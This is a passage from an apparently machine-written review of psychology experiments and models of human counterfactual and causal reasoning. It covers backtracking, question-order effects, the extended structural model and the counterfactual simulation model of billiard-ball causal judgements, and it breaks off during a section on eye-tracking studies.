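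Hiddleston's and Pearl's theories make the same prediction more often when causal links are unreliable. If marksmen usually obey orders but not always, a marksman can ignore an order without violating a causal law. On Hiddleston's theory, people can then imagine that he didn't fire and still assume that the order was given. His theory therefore predicts more backtracking when causes always produce their effects than when they usually do, while Pearl's predicts none in either case.

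In *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rips and Edwards, 2013), participants learned how simple machines worked and answered questions of the form "If component X had not operated, would component Y have operated?" They backtracked more when a component "always" made the next one operate than when it "usually" did. They also backtracked less when the question said that X "had failed" instead of "had not operated". A failure suggests a fault in the component itself, so people have less reason to look further back for an explanation.

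One of these machines had the same structure as Sloman and Lagnado's abstract argument. When its links always worked and the question said "had not operated", almost everyone answered that the other components would not have operated either. This nearly reversed the earlier result, in which about 80% of students answered yes. Lance Rips had found in 2010 that answers to backtracking questions changed with how common the possible causes were and whether one alone could produce the effect. A theory that forbids backtracking cannot explain why these details matter, but Rips found that Hiddleston's theory did not fully fit the answers either.

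Dehghani and colleagues found backtracking that neither theory predicts. They gave 58 students at Northwestern University stories about three balls that had all moved, and asked them to answer questions on a scale from 0 ("definitely no") to 10 ("definitely yes").

| What the students read | Question | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| C moves 90% of the time A moves, and 10% of the time B moves | If C had not moved, would A have moved? | 3.4 |
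| (same story) | If C had not moved, would B have moved? | 6.1 |
| A causes B to move 5% of the time, and C 100% of the time | If B had not moved, would C have moved? | 8.4 |
| (same story) | If C had not moved, would B have moved? | 4.0 |
| A causes B to move 95% of the time, and C 100% of the time | If B had not moved, would C have moved? | 7.0 |
| (same story) | If C had not moved, would B have moved? | 3.7 |

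On Pearl's account, every answer should be 10, because none of the questions is about an effect of the ball that is imagined not to move. Hiddleston's theory explains the low answers of 4.0 and 3.7. In those cases C always moves when A does, so if C had not moved, A could not have moved either, and nothing would have moved B. The theory explains the answers to the first story less well, because there the laws allow C to stay still while A and B both move.

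Dehghani and colleagues propose that people want the supposed event to have an explanation. People first consider how surprising the event would be if its causes had stayed the same. If it would be too surprising, they change the cause that best explains it, then ask whether that change needs an explanation too. In the first story, A staying still explains why C stays still better than B staying still does, so people change A.

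The evidence for this is uneven. The first story describes only how often the balls move together, not whether any ball moves another, so students who took it as a correlation could have inferred A from C without departing from Pearl's theory. The explanation account also predicts that people will change A more readily when B's link to it is strong. The fall from 8.4 to 7.0 fits this prediction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

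One experiment used a story about a lifeboat to test how far back in a chain of causes people go when they imagine a different outcome. The captain of an overloaded boat decides to search for a missing child. The crew find her, and the boat sinks when she climbs aboard. When 36 students supposed that the boat had not sunk, their mean answer was 4.5 for whether the crew would have found the child and 6.2 for whether the captain would have decided to search. They were more willing to change the immediate cause than the decision behind it. When the crew picked up both a child and a cook, the students were slightly more willing to suppose that the crew had not found the cook (6.5) than that they had not found the child (7.0), presumably because a cook weighs more.

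### The order of the questions

Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado noticed in *Back on track* (2013) that the conflicting studies had asked their questions in different orders. Sloman and Lagnado asked about the final effect, D, before the first cause, A. Rips and Edwards let people choose the order, and most worked from left to right across the machine diagram, starting with A.

The order might matter because Pearl's method lets a person answer the question about D without thinking about A. If B had not operated, C would still have operated, and C is enough for D. Someone who starts with the question about A has to consider straight away how B could have been off while A was on.

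Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated the Rips and Edwards study with 40 people, who each answered 72 questions about eight machines. The average answers in the two studies were very similar (r = 0.92). One of the machines always worked and needed both B and C for D. For this machine, 24 people backtracked all the way from B, and 8 answered as Pearl's theory predicts.

In the main experiment, 320 people each answered three questions about a single machine. For half of them, every component was on and they supposed that B had been off. For the other half, every component was off and they supposed that B had been on. They then answered whether each of A, C and D would have operated, would not have operated, or might have. A computer asked about the components in the order A, C, D or D, C, A, and locked each answer before showing the next question. In some machines either B or C was enough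 to make D operate, and in others D needed both.

Of the 160 people who started with A, 36 gave all three answers that Hiddleston's theory predicts and 42 gave all three that Pearl's predicts. Of the 160 who started with D, 15 followed Hiddleston and 68 followed Pearl.

The order of the questions also changed answers about D when, as expected, they depended on whether the reasoner backtracked to A. This was the case when everything was on and either B or C was enough to make D operate. Gerstenberg and colleagues scored "would have operated" as 1, "might have" as 0 and "would not have" as −1. The mean answer about D without B was 0.5 for people who answered the question about D first and 0 for people who answered the one about A first. When D needed both B and C, losing B was enough to stop it whatever happened to A, and the order made no reliable difference.

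About half the people in each group gave a set of answers that fitted neither theory, perhaps because they reasoned about one part of the machine at a time. Suppose someone has said that D would still have operated without B. C must then have operated, because nothing else could have produced D. When she is then asked about A, she is imagining C on and B off, although A normally switches on both. She can say that A was on and B had a fault, or that A was off and C came on by itself. This would explain why, on average, answers about A were closer to "might have" than answers about C or D.

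This result suggests that neither undoing nor backtracking is people's fixed way of reading a counterfactual. Most people can do both, and an earlier question can influence which they do. But question order does not explain all of the results. People backtracked more in the first experiment, where they answered many questions about several machines, than in the second, where they answered three questions about one machine. Gerstenberg and colleagues suspect that comparing machines whose parts "always" or "usually" work encourages people to think about the whole system.

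### Keeping some of the facts

John usually takes 20 to 30 minutes to drive to work, but today he took 40. If he had taken less than 40, how long would he have taken? Quillien, Szollosi and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Causal inference shapes counterfactual plausibility* to show that some answers seem better than others even though none is clearly correct. Two minutes is absurd, but 33 minutes, which is between his usual time and today's, is reasonable.

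Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp's extended structural model, published in 2015, includes this kind of compromise. Pearl's reasoner carries all the background factors she has inferred into the imagined world unchanged. In the extended model, each factor may instead return to what is usual:

P(U* | U) = s δ(U) + (1 − s) P(U)

U is a background factor in the actual world, and U* is the same factor in the imagined one. P(U) gives the usual probabilities of U's values, and δ(U) puts all the probability on its actual value. The stability parameter, s, runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the imagined world keeps every background fact, and at 0 it keeps none. If the reasoner is unsure what value the factor had, she replaces δ(U) with her probabilities for it after seeing the evidence.

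Lucas and Kemp's example is a chain in which cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm and the alarm annoys the neighbours. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues assign probabilities to it in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*. Someone cooks bacon on half of all days. Bacon sets off the alarm with probability 0.67, and the alarm annoys the neighbours with probability 0.67. The alarm and the neighbours' annoyance can each also have another cause, present with probability 0.20. Today all three events happened. Would the neighbours have been annoyed if the alarm had not gone off?

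1. Infer the background facts. If the alarm sounds, the neighbours are annoyed with probability 1 − 0.33 × 0.80, or about 0.73. They were annoyed, so the probability that another source of annoyance was present rises from 0.20 to 0.20/0.73, which is 0.27.
2. Let them return partly to normal. At a stability of 0.5, the probability of another source of annoyance in the imagined world is halfway between 0.27 and 0.20, or 0.236.
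3. Compute forward. Without the alarm, only another source could have annoyed the neighbours, so the answer is 0.236.

A person who ignored what happened today would answer 0.20, and one who used all of it would answer 0.27. The answers are close because the alarm already explains the neighbours' annoyance, so the reasoner learns little from it about other sources.

The choice between undoing and backtracking matters more when the question is whether anyone would have cooked bacon. In the extended model, a reasoner can treat the missing alarm as either an intervention or an observation within the imagined world. If somebody had intervened by taking out the battery, the silence would not be evidence about the bacon. At a stability of 0.5, the probability of bacon would then be 0.75, halfway between 1 (what happened) and 0.50 (what is usual).

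If the reasoner instead imagines finding that the alarm had not sounded, the silence counts against bacon. The probability that bacon would set off the alarm was 0.91 after seeing today's events, and it falls to 0.788 at a stability of 0.5. Bacon would therefore fail to set off the alarm with probability 0.212. Other causes of the alarm are equally likely with or without bacon, so they cancel out, and the probability of bacon is

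0.75 × 0.212 / (0.75 × 0.212 + 0.25) = 0.389

| Stability | Neighbours annoyed without the alarm | Bacon, if someone had disabled the alarm | Bacon, if the alarm had simply not sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore today's facts) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.75 | 0.389 |
| 1 (keep all of them) | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |

A stability below 1 therefore allows backtracking but doesn't require it. The figure of 0.389 is also higher than the 0.25 someone would give on an ordinary day when the alarm was silent, because the imagined day still resembles the actual day, when there was bacon.

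### How well the extended model fits

Lucas and Kemp tested their model in six experiments and on data from four of Rips's experiments. It predicted both individual and average answers better than several alternatives. However, the model has a free parameter for stability and allows two interpretations of a premise, so it might fit well only because it is flexible. Two later studies tested it in new ways.

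People could answer "33 minutes" about John because they infer that traffic was heavy and keep most of it in the imagined world, or because 33 is close to 40. To separate these explanations, Quillien and colleagues looked for a case in which the model predicts that the counterfactual answer will move away from the actual value. Participants learned about an invented animal that eats between 1 and 10 berries a day. It eats very few or very many on days when it has a certain enzyme in its blood, and a moderate number on other days.

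Suppose that the animal ate one berry today, so it probably had the enzyme. If people imagine that it ate more than one but still had the enzyme, they should infer that it would probably have eaten either two or three berries or nine or ten. If they merely preferred numbers close to one, they would favour low numbers. The 207 participants in the analysis rated each possible number, and their ratings shifted towards both extremes, as predicted. This pattern was weak or absent when the story instead said that eating berries affected the enzyme, even though the statistics were the same. The ratings also stayed closer to the one berry the animal had eaten than the usual frequencies alone would imply.

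This is good evidence that people infer the causes of what happened and then change them only a little. It comes from people who had learned the system well. Quillien and colleagues excluded 61 participants who had learned the frequencies poorly and 26 who had misunderstood the direction of causation.

Rehder and colleagues tested the model on a larger system with unreliable links, in which hormone A causes B, and B and C each cause D. Forty-seven students first made ordinary predictions about mice. They then saw which hormones five particular mice had, and judged what would have been likely if a test had found one hormone absent instead of present, or the reverse. They also rated how far one hormone was responsible for another. Later researchers have built on the extended model to explain this kind of judgement.

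The model's predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average counterfactual judgements, but at only 0.64 when Rehder and colleagues calculated the correlation for each student and averaged the results. The best-fitting value of the stability parameter also varied widely between students. Some kept nearly all the facts about the mouse, while about a fifth hardly distinguished the counterfactual questions from ordinary predictions. The median was 0.26, so the typical student relied more on what is usual than on the facts of the case.

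A second model fitted almost as well. It has the same background factors as the extended model, but the reasoner starts from the inferred states of those factors and changes them in a limited number of random steps, as in the mutation sampler. Answers stay close to the facts after a few steps, as they do when stability is high, and move closer to what is usual as the number of steps grows. The data therefore support a compromise between the facts and what is usual, but do not show whether people reach it by weighting the two or by sampling.

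The two models shared some errors. For a mouse with hormones A, C and D but not B, both gave D a higher probability without C than the students did. In both models, B could appear in the imagined mouse and produce D, but the students seem to have kept B absent. B does not depend on C, so the students were holding fixed something that removing C could not affect, which is closer to Pearl's rule than to an even return to normal.

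### A model that always backtracks

The extended model does not explain why the order of questions matters, because it answers each question afresh. Navarre and colleagues (2026) added a memory for earlier answers and fitted the result to the data from the 320 people in Gerstenberg and colleagues' main experiment. In their model, an answer becomes a fact about the imagined world. When the next question comes, the reasoner includes each earlier answer as evidence with probability P_keep, and computes

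P(Y* | what happened, the supposition, the earlier answers kept)

Here Y* is the event in the imagined world that the question is about. The model outputs yes more often when this probability is higher.

In the firing-squad example, a person first says that the prisoner would still have died if B had not fired. That requires C to have fired, which suggests that the officer gave the order. When she then considers the officer, the best explanation for B not firing is that B ignored the order. Someone who considers the officer first has not already assumed that C fired, so a missing order explains B not firing at least as well as disobedience does.

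On this account, the first person backtracks as much as the second. She reasons from B's silence to a cause, B's disobedience, but her answers look like Pearl's because none of the questions mentions this unobserved factor. Navarre and colleagues suggest that the same idea could explain why people backtrack less when a component is said to have "failed" than when it is said to "not operate", since "failed" implies a cause inside the component.

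They compared four models, one for each combination of backtracking or intervening and carrying answers forward or not. The main score is the sum, over all 960 answers, of −log of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose, so lower is better. For the second score, they fitted each model to seven of the eight versions of the experiment and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each version. AIC and BIC are scores that penalise extra parameters.

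| Model | Score on all answers | Mean score on the version left out | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracks, carries answers forward | 502.0 | 64.6 | 1024.1 | 1071.1 |
| Intervenes, carries answers forward | 574.7 | 72.2 | 1167.3 | 1209.7 |
| Backtracks, answers each question afresh | 572.9 | 75.4 | 1163.7 | 1206.0 |
| Intervenes, answers each question afresh | 612.6 | 77.2 | 1241.3 | 1278.9 |
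| Guesses at random | 665.4 | 83.2 | – | – |

The first model scored best on every measure and reproduced the order effects in all the versions. Its lead was clear, but it predicted single answers weakly. A score of 64.6 over 120 answers means that it typically gave a probability of about 58% to the answer a person chose in a version it had not been fitted to, compared with 53% for the worst of the four models and 50% for guessing. No model could predict these answers very well, because people often disagreed on identical questions.

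In the best fit, people kept an earlier answer about two-thirds of the time (P_keep = 0.66), and stability was just below 1. Backtracking is still possible when stability is that high, because if B did not operate, some background factor must have been different. The model changes as few of these factors as possible, and the one it changes may be the one behind A or the one that links A to B.

Other fitted values are harder to take literally. The links in these machines were supposed to work every time, but in the best fit A makes B operate only 59% of the time. Without some unreliability, the model would allow B to be off only if A was off. People may have doubted that the machine always worked, or the fitted values may compensate for some other feature of their answers. The stability parameter also depends heavily on the rest of the model. When Navarre and colleagues removed the memory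 for earlier answers, the best value for stability dropped from almost 1 to 0.29. It is therefore risky to compare the near-perfect stability here with the 0.26 in the study of mice and conclude that people keep more facts about machines.

A reanalysis of one dataset can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce the pattern in it and that some simpler mechanisms fit worse, but not that the mechanism would predict a new pattern. Navarre and colleagues built their model to explain an order effect they already knew about, and the left-out version used for testing had the same kind of machine and the same wording. The test did not cover the suggestion about "failed". The model also outputs only yes or no, although the participants could say "might have".

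It is harder to establish that people always backtrack than that they carry answers forward. Cutting the arrow from A to B gives the same answers about A, C and D as changing an unobserved factor that disables that connection. None of the four models combined intervening on some occasions with backtracking on others, so comparing them does not rule out that people do both. A new experiment could take people who say that A would still have operated and ask them why B did not. If they backtrack to an unobserved factor, they should expect a fault in B or in its connection to A. They should also be less willing to say that A would still have operated after learning that such faults never happen.

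## Judging what caused what in physical scenes

Participants in the previous section's experiments were told what to imagine, so the results cannot show whether people imagine such things when simply asked what caused an event, as the comparison claim requires. Written stories are a poor test of this because they often have to state what would have happened otherwise, which may prompt readers to think about it. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, instead used short animated clips of billiard balls, so viewers had to work out the alternative for themselves.

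In the basic task, the viewer looks down on a table with a small gate in its left wall. Balls A and B enter from the right and collide, and B then goes through the gate or misses it. The viewer rates to what extent A caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so.

### Removing a ball and running the scene again

The counterfactual simulation model assumes that people have a rough version of physics in their heads, similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. To judge whether A caused B to go through the gate, the model takes these steps:

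1. Record what happened in the clip.
2. Remove A from the scene and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the scene again. Until the moment of the collision, B moves as it did in the clip. After that, change its direction slightly and at random at every time step, because nobody can predict its path exactly.
4. Repeat this many times and count the runs in which the outcome differs from the actual one.

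The proportion of runs with a different outcome is the model's measure of whether-causation:

P_W(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C))

C is the candidate cause, e is the actual outcome, e′ is the outcome in a rerun and S is everything that happened in the clip. Suppose B went through the gate in the clip but misses it in 750 of 1,000 reruns without A. A is then a whether-cause to degree 0.75. If B had missed the gate in the clip, the same reruns would make A a preventer to degree 0.25, because B goes through the gate in 250 of them.

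Removing a ball is an intervention like Pearl's do(X = x), except that it acts on an object instead of a variable. The size of the random changes is a free parameter. Larger changes make the model's prediction of where B would have gone less certain, which moves its ratings closer to the middle of the scale.

*Noisy Newtons*, a 2012 paper by Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues, reports an early test. Twenty people watched 18 clips that stopped just after the collision and judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Another 22 people watched the full clips and judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome. The first group's answers predicted the second group's almost perfectly (r = 0.99). The causal ratings did not depend on whether B went through the middle of the gate or only just got in.

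### Wolff's force theory

The strongest rival account is a process theory that the psychologist Phillip Wolff proposed in 2007, in which people judge causes from the forces they see acting, without mentally rerunning the scene. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, describes it in terms of an agent that acts, a patient that it acts on, and an endstate that the patient may or may not reach. The agent and the patient each contribute a force with a direction and a strength, and the sum of the two forces determines where the patient goes. Different arrangements of forces correspond to different causal words.

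| Word | Does the patient's own force point to the endstate? | Do the two forces agree in direction? | Does the patient reach the endstate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused | no | no | yes |
| Enabled | yes | yes | yes |
| Prevented | yes | no | no |
| Despite | yes | no | yes |

A toy boat is on a pond, with a cone to the north of it. The boat's own force is 3 units east, and a set of fans pushes it with a force of 3 units west and 4 north. The two forces add up to 4 units north, so the fans cause the boat to hit the cone. If the boat is already heading north and the fans blow from behind, they enable it to hit the cone. If its own force is 3 units north and the fans blow south with a force of 5, they prevent it from hitting the cone. If they blow south with a force of only 2, the boat hits the cone despite the fans.

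Wolff found that this scheme accurately predicted which words people chose in various situations. Unlike a simple test of dependence, it distinguishes "caused" from "enabled", and like other process theories, it can handle overdetermination. Viewers also need to know only what happened in front of them to apply it.

Wolff's theory predicts which word people will use but not how strongly they will agree that it applies. For the 2012 comparison, Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore built their own numerical version. It compared B's direction just before and just after the collision with the direction of the gate. The more the collision turned B towards the gate, the more A should count as a cause if B went in. Its predictions correlated with the causal ratings at 0.77. A better version might have correlated more strongly, because each of the 18 clips showed a different collision and a model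 could in principle have used those differences.

### The same collision with a different alternative

To rule this out, Gerstenberg and colleagues ran an experiment with 18 clips, including five matched pairs. The two clips in a pair showed the same collision, with each ball following exactly the same path, but differed in what would have happened without the collision. They first reported the experiment in 2014, in *From counterfactual simulation to causal judgment*, and gave a fuller account in 2021.

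In some pairs, the only difference was the position of a brick that neither ball touched. In one clip, the brick would have blocked B if A had not knocked B onto another path. In the other, the brick was out of the way, and B would have gone through the gate even if A had not hit it. Other pairs used a teleporter that could carry B to the gate. The teleporter was on in one clip and off in the other, but B never entered it.

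The 82 participants gave very different ratings to the two clips in a pair. If they had judged causes only from the forces in the collision, they would have given both clips the same rating. When B went through the gate, they rated A as a strong cause if B would otherwise have missed, and gave A low ratings if B would have gone in anyway. When B missed, they only said that A had prevented it from going in if B would have gone in without A.

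In Wolff's force theory, the direction of a patient's own force defines its tendency, and that direction was the same in both clips. A defender of the theory could instead say that a ball heading for a brick has no tendency to reach the gate. But B never reached the brick, so "tendency" would then mean what B would have done without A, which would make the theory counterfactual.

The participants also judged what would have happened without A. The simulation matched these judgements well when it included a little noise (r = 0.96), and less well with none (r = 0.86). How closely the counterfactual judgements correlated with the causal ones depended on which came first. Among people who made the counterfactual judgements first, the correlation was 0.99, but these people had already watched each clip again with A removed before they judged causes.

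The people who judged causes first are a better test, because nobody had mentioned counterfactuals to them. Their ratings correlated at 0.92. They gave A somewhat more credit in three clips in which B would have gone in anyway, perhaps because A had at least hit B. Eye movements provide similar evidence. *Eye-tracking causality*, by Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, found that viewers asked only about causes also looked along the path B would have taken without A.

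A 2009 study by Chang also compared force with dependence. A toy train ran into a house of cards after a person had either pushed the train or opened a gate that would have stopped it. How far people judged the person to be a cause depended on whether a second train, coming from the other side, would have knocked the cards down anyway. It made no difference whether the person had pushed the train or opened the gate, even though only the push transferred force.

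### Looking back and looking ahead

Viewers could pass the matched-pair test without imagining how the past might have gone differently. They might predict where B is heading before the collision, remember the prediction and compare it with the result. Everything relevant in the billiard clips is visible from the start, so Pearl's first step, inferring the hidden background facts, is almost unnecessary, and a prediction and a counterfactual usually agree.

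A viewer's prediction can differ from her later counterfactual judgment if something relevant happens in between. Suppose B is rolling towards the gate and the viewer predicts that it will go in without A's help. A then knocks B onto another path that also leads through the gate, and a moment later a block slides across B's original path. The viewer now knows that B would have hit the block without A, so A made a difference, although her earlier prediction implied that it would make none.

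Gerstenberg (2022), in *What would have happened?*, compared both kinds of judgement with people's causal ratings. Judgements about what would have happened closely fitted those ratings, while the hypothetical judgements did not predict them. The result suggests that viewers use what they learned from the actual events when they imagine the alternative. It is harder to explain if they only compare the outcome with an expectation they formed beforehand.

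### Four ways to make a difference

In the matched clips, A always hit B, so contact could not explain why people rated A differently. With three balls, removing a ball is not always enough to show what caused the outcome. Suppose ball B rolls into a stationary ball A, and A then rolls into the target, ball E, and knocks it through the gate. If A had not been there, B would have hit E and knocked it in. A therefore fails the whether test, even though A pushed E through the gate.

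Gerstenberg and colleagues handle such cases with a second test. The model moves A's starting position very slightly and checks whether E would have gone through the gate at even a slightly different place or time. If so, A is a how-cause:

P_H(C → Δe) = P(Δe′ ≠ Δe | S, change(C))

Here Δe is the outcome described in fine detail, including exactly where and when it happened. Whether-causation can take any value from 0 to 1, but how-causation is binary.

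The model also includes two tests that change the other candidate causes. A ball is a sufficient cause if it would have made the difference between the target going in and missing even with the other candidates removed. It is a robust cause if it would still have made that difference with the other candidates slightly moved. A golfer's putt is robust if the ball would have gone in even if the wind had changed.

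P_S(C → e) = P_W(C → e | the others removed)

P_R(C → e) = P_W(C → e | the others slightly moved)

The predicted rating is a weighted sum of the four measures:

rating = α + P_DM × (β₁P_W + β₂P_H + β₃P_S + β₄P_R)

P_DM is the probability that removing the ball would have changed the outcome even slightly. If P_DM is zero, the ball was not a cause and gets only the baseline rating, α. The weights β show how much people care about each measure, and Gerstenberg and colleagues estimate them from people's ratings.

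In an invented clip, ball E is at rest in front of the gate. A and B hit it at the same moment, and it goes in. To rate A as a cause, the model runs the scene 1,000 times for each measure except how-causation, which needs only one run.

| Test of ball A | Invented result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A. Does anything about E's path change? | yes, in all 1,000 runs | P_DM = 1 |
| Remove A. Does E miss? | in 700 runs | P_W = 0.7 |
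| Move A's start slightly. Does E's path change? | yes | P_H = 1 |
| Remove B. Does E go in with A but not without it? | in 400 runs | P_S = 0.4 |
| Move B's start slightly. Does E go in with A but not without it? | in 600 runs | P_R = 0.6 |

In the three-ball experiment below, the fitted baseline was about 11 on a 100-point scale, and the weights were about 29 for whether-causation, 25 for how-causation and 32 for sufficiency. The predicted rating for A is therefore 11 + 29 × 0.7 + 25 × 1 + 32 × 0.4, or about 69. The researchers left out robustness because it was so closely correlated with whether-causation in their clips (r = 0.93) that they could not separate the two.

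### Judgements about three balls

In the experiment, 41 people watched 32 clips and rated how responsible A and B each were for E going through the gate or missing it. A replication that asked about "caused" and "prevented" rather than responsibility gave very similar results. The table shows the model's values and people's mean ratings for five of the clips.

| What happened | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient | Model's rating | People's rating |
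|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B hits A, and A hits E | A | 0.34 | 1 | 0 | 46 | 59 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 87 | 79 |
| A and B hit E together, and both are needed | A | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 | 66 | 76 |
| | B | 0.89 | 1 | 0.11 | 66 | 75 |
| A and B hit E together, and either is enough | A | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 68 | 76 |
| | B | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 68 | 76 |
| B knocks A out of E's way | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
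| | B | 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 34 | 39 |
| A hits E just before B would have | A | 0.23 | 1 | 1 | 75 | 92 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 4 |

The model's predictions correlated with the mean ratings at 0.61 when it used only whether-causation. Adding how-causation raised this to 0.82, and then adding sufficiency raised it to 0.87. Sufficiency explains why people gave equal ratings when both balls were needed and when either was enough (overdetermination). Without sufficiency, the model wrongly predicts lower ratings for overdetermination.

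Gerstenberg and colleagues also tested a rival model that uses only what happened in the clip. They based it on the psychologist Peter White's list of clues to causation, such as whether a ball was moving at first, how fast it moved and whether it touched the target. This model had ten predictors but fitted less well (r = 0.77). Its most useful predictor by far was whether the ball had transferred force to E, which in these clips is the same as how-causation.

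The clip in which A hits E just before B would have is a problem for the model. Nearly everyone gave A a rating close to the maximum, but the model predicts a lower one because E would have gone in anyway. Assuming that people ignore B because it did nothing would explain the high ratings, but people clearly took the brick in the matched clips into account, even though it did nothing either. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that people ignore a potential cause that did nothing but not an obstacle that did nothing. Process theories explain A's high ratings without this extra assumption.

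Participants also disagreed in ways the averages don't show. When B knocked A out of E's way, some people rated B close to zero and others rated it highly. When participants were grouped statistically, some cared mostly about how-causation, and others more about whether-causation and sufficiency. They may have understood the question differently, since "responsible for E going through the gate" could mean responsible for whether E went through or for how it did.

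The model also uses its two main measures to define the words that Wolff set out to explain. "Caused" requires both whether-causation and how-causation, "enabled" requires whether-causation, and "affected" requires at least one of the two. So a ball that knocks an obstacle out of E's way enables E to go in, while a ball that only speeds E up on its way affects it. Combined with a model of how speakers choose their words, these definitions predicted well which description people would pick for a clip.

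### Causes that do nothing and blocks that stay still

People also say that one thing happened because another did not, as in "The ball went in because nothing hit it". Such omissions are hard for process theories to explain, because an event that does not happen cannot transfer force. In 2010, Wolff and two colleagues extended force theory by adding a "virtual force", one that would have been present if the situation had been different. They still held that simple causal judgements need no counterfactuals, but their extension uses one to explain omissions.

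According to the counterfactual simulation model, people judge whether an omission caused an outcome by imagining an event added, rather than an object removed. To judge whether object B went through the gate because object A didn't hit it, a viewer imagines A hitting B and works out where B would have gone. If B would probably have missed the gate, she judges that it went through because A didn't hit it. According to Gerstenberg, the model predicts people's judgements about such omissions.

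The same idea applies when nothing moves. In one study, people saw blocks stacked on a table and judged how responsible one block was for the others staying on the table. Another group judged how many of the others would fall if someone took that block away. The more blocks the second group expected to fall, the more responsible the first group judged the block to be. Models based on visible features, such as the tower's height or the block's position, predicted the ratings less well. *Mental Jenga* (Zhou, Smith and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a counterfactual simulation model of physical support.

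These results are good evidence that one procedure can cover several kinds of causal judgement. They are weaker evidence against force theories, at least for the blocks, because a block in a tower pushes on its neighbours. A force theory would still have to explain why a block's responsibility rises with the number of others that would fall without it.

### Too many balls to simulate

All the clips so far had at most three balls. In 2026, Lu, Bechlivanidis and Gerstenberg, in *Causal judgments in complex situations*, tested the model on more crowded tables. They made 20 clips with 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 balls, four clips of each kind, in which B always went through the gate. Three groups of 50 people watched the same clips, and each group answered one question on a scale from 0 to 100:

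- Would B have gone through the gate if A had not been there?
- Did A influence how B went through the gate?
- Did A cause B to go through the gate?

The first question should become harder as balls are added. Removing one ball can change the paths of many others, and small errors in imagining those paths grow with every collision. Another ball might also have hit B if A had not. People can track only a handful of moving objects at once, and they seem able to imagine the motion of even fewer.

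Lu and colleagues measured certainty by how far an answer was from the middle of the scale, with 0 for the midpoint and 100 for either end. As the number of balls rose from 2 to 12, mean certainty fell from 89.8 to 62.1 for the whether question and from 86.8 to 78.2 for the how question. People were more certain overall when answering the how question, but the difference in how steeply certainty fell was not statistically reliable.

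They then used the first two groups' mean answers for each clip to predict the third group's causal ratings. (They reversed the whether answers, so that a high number meant that A had made a difference.)

| Judgements used to predict causal ratings | Correlation across the 20 clips | Weight when both are used | People best fitted by this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether only | 0.81 | 0.19 | 12 (24%) |
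| How only | 0.935 | 0.72 | 29 (58%) |
| Both | 0.941 | – | 9 (18%) |

How-judgements alone predicted the causal ratings almost as well as how- and whether-judgements together. In the earlier three-ball experiment, by contrast, the two measures had similar weights, and a model with whether-causation, how-causation and sufficiency was the best fit for 39 of the 41 participants.

The result can be read as support for process theories, because testing for how-causation in this model amounts to tracking contact. Suppose A hits a grey ball, which then hits B. A small shift in A's starting position changes the angles of both collisions, so B crosses the gate at a slightly different point. If no chain of collisions connects A to B, the same shift leaves B's path unchanged. The test is counterfactual in form, but a viewer can get the same answer by watching for collisions. The instructions for the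 how question also explained "influence" as direct contact or a chain of collisions. So most people's causal ratings were best predicted by other people's answers to a question about contact.

As the number of balls rose, people's whether-judgements agreed less and less with the simulation, while their how-judgements remained accurate. In the most crowded clips, people's answers to the two questions were almost perfectly correlated, although the simulation's answers were not. People who were asked what would have happened without A seem to have answered largely by considering whether A had touched B. Lu and colleagues suggest that people rely on force transfer when simulating the alternative becomes too difficult, and they see this as a sensible shortcut. The shortcut usually works. Whether-causation and how-causation correlated at 0.69 in a large set of randomly generated clips, and Lu and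 colleagues had deliberately chosen clips in which the two were less closely related.

The shortcut explains the errors in crowded clips better than it explains why how-judgements mattered so much overall. How-judgements already had the larger weight in the set of clips with 2, 3 and 6 balls, where simulation should have been easier. The choice of clips may partly explain this. In the matched pairs, A always hit B, so only what would have happened without A could affect the ratings. In the new clips, A sometimes had no contact with B, even through other balls, so contact could affect the ratings too. The new clips also left out prevention, and results from the earlier experiment had hinted that contact matters less when people judge what prevented an outcome.

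A pure contact theory still cannot explain the matched pairs, or why whether-judgements best predicted the causal ratings of a quarter of the people in the new study. The counts of individuals are approximate, because Lu and colleagues predicted each person's ratings from other people's average answers. Someone who simulated the alternative but reached an unusual conclusion about it would have looked like someone who did not simulate it.

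With only four clips at each level, Lu and colleagues had to pool three levels at a time to look for changes, and they describe these analyses as exploratory. The number of balls is also a crude measure of difficulty, because adding balls can add collisions, lengthen the chain from A to B and create other ways for B to reach the gate. The experiment did not separate these effects. Lu and colleagues propose testing whether people give each kind of information more weight when they are surer of it. If so, people should give whether-causation less weight when they can't tell what would have happened, even with only a few balls.

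## Eye-tracking studies

The crowded clips suggest that people can give answers that fit one account of causal reasoning but reach them in another way. Eye movements give some evidence of how people reach their answers. When ball A knocks ball B off course, B never travels along the rest of its original path. Someone who judges causes only from contact and force has no reason to look along that path, but someone who works out where B would have gone without A does.

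### Looking where the ball did not go

Gerstenberg and colleagues tested this in *Eye-tracking causality* (2017) with 18 clips of two balls, A and B, colliding. B clearly missed the gate in six clips, clearly went through it in six, and narrowly missed or narrowly went through in the other six. In each set of six, B would clearly have missed without A in two clips and clearly have gone through in two, and the outcome without A would have been close in the other two.

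Three groups of 10 people watched the same clips, and each group rated a different kind of statement. The statements for the causal group never mentioned what would have happened otherwise. All participants knew in advance what they would rate, and they watched each clip twice before answering.

An eye tracker recorded where each person looked, and the researchers counted saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another. They called a jump counterfactual if it landed close to the path B would have taken without A, and well beyond the point where the balls met. For this analysis they used only jumps made before the collision, because afterwards A often rolled along much of the same path, and a person looking there might have been looking at A.

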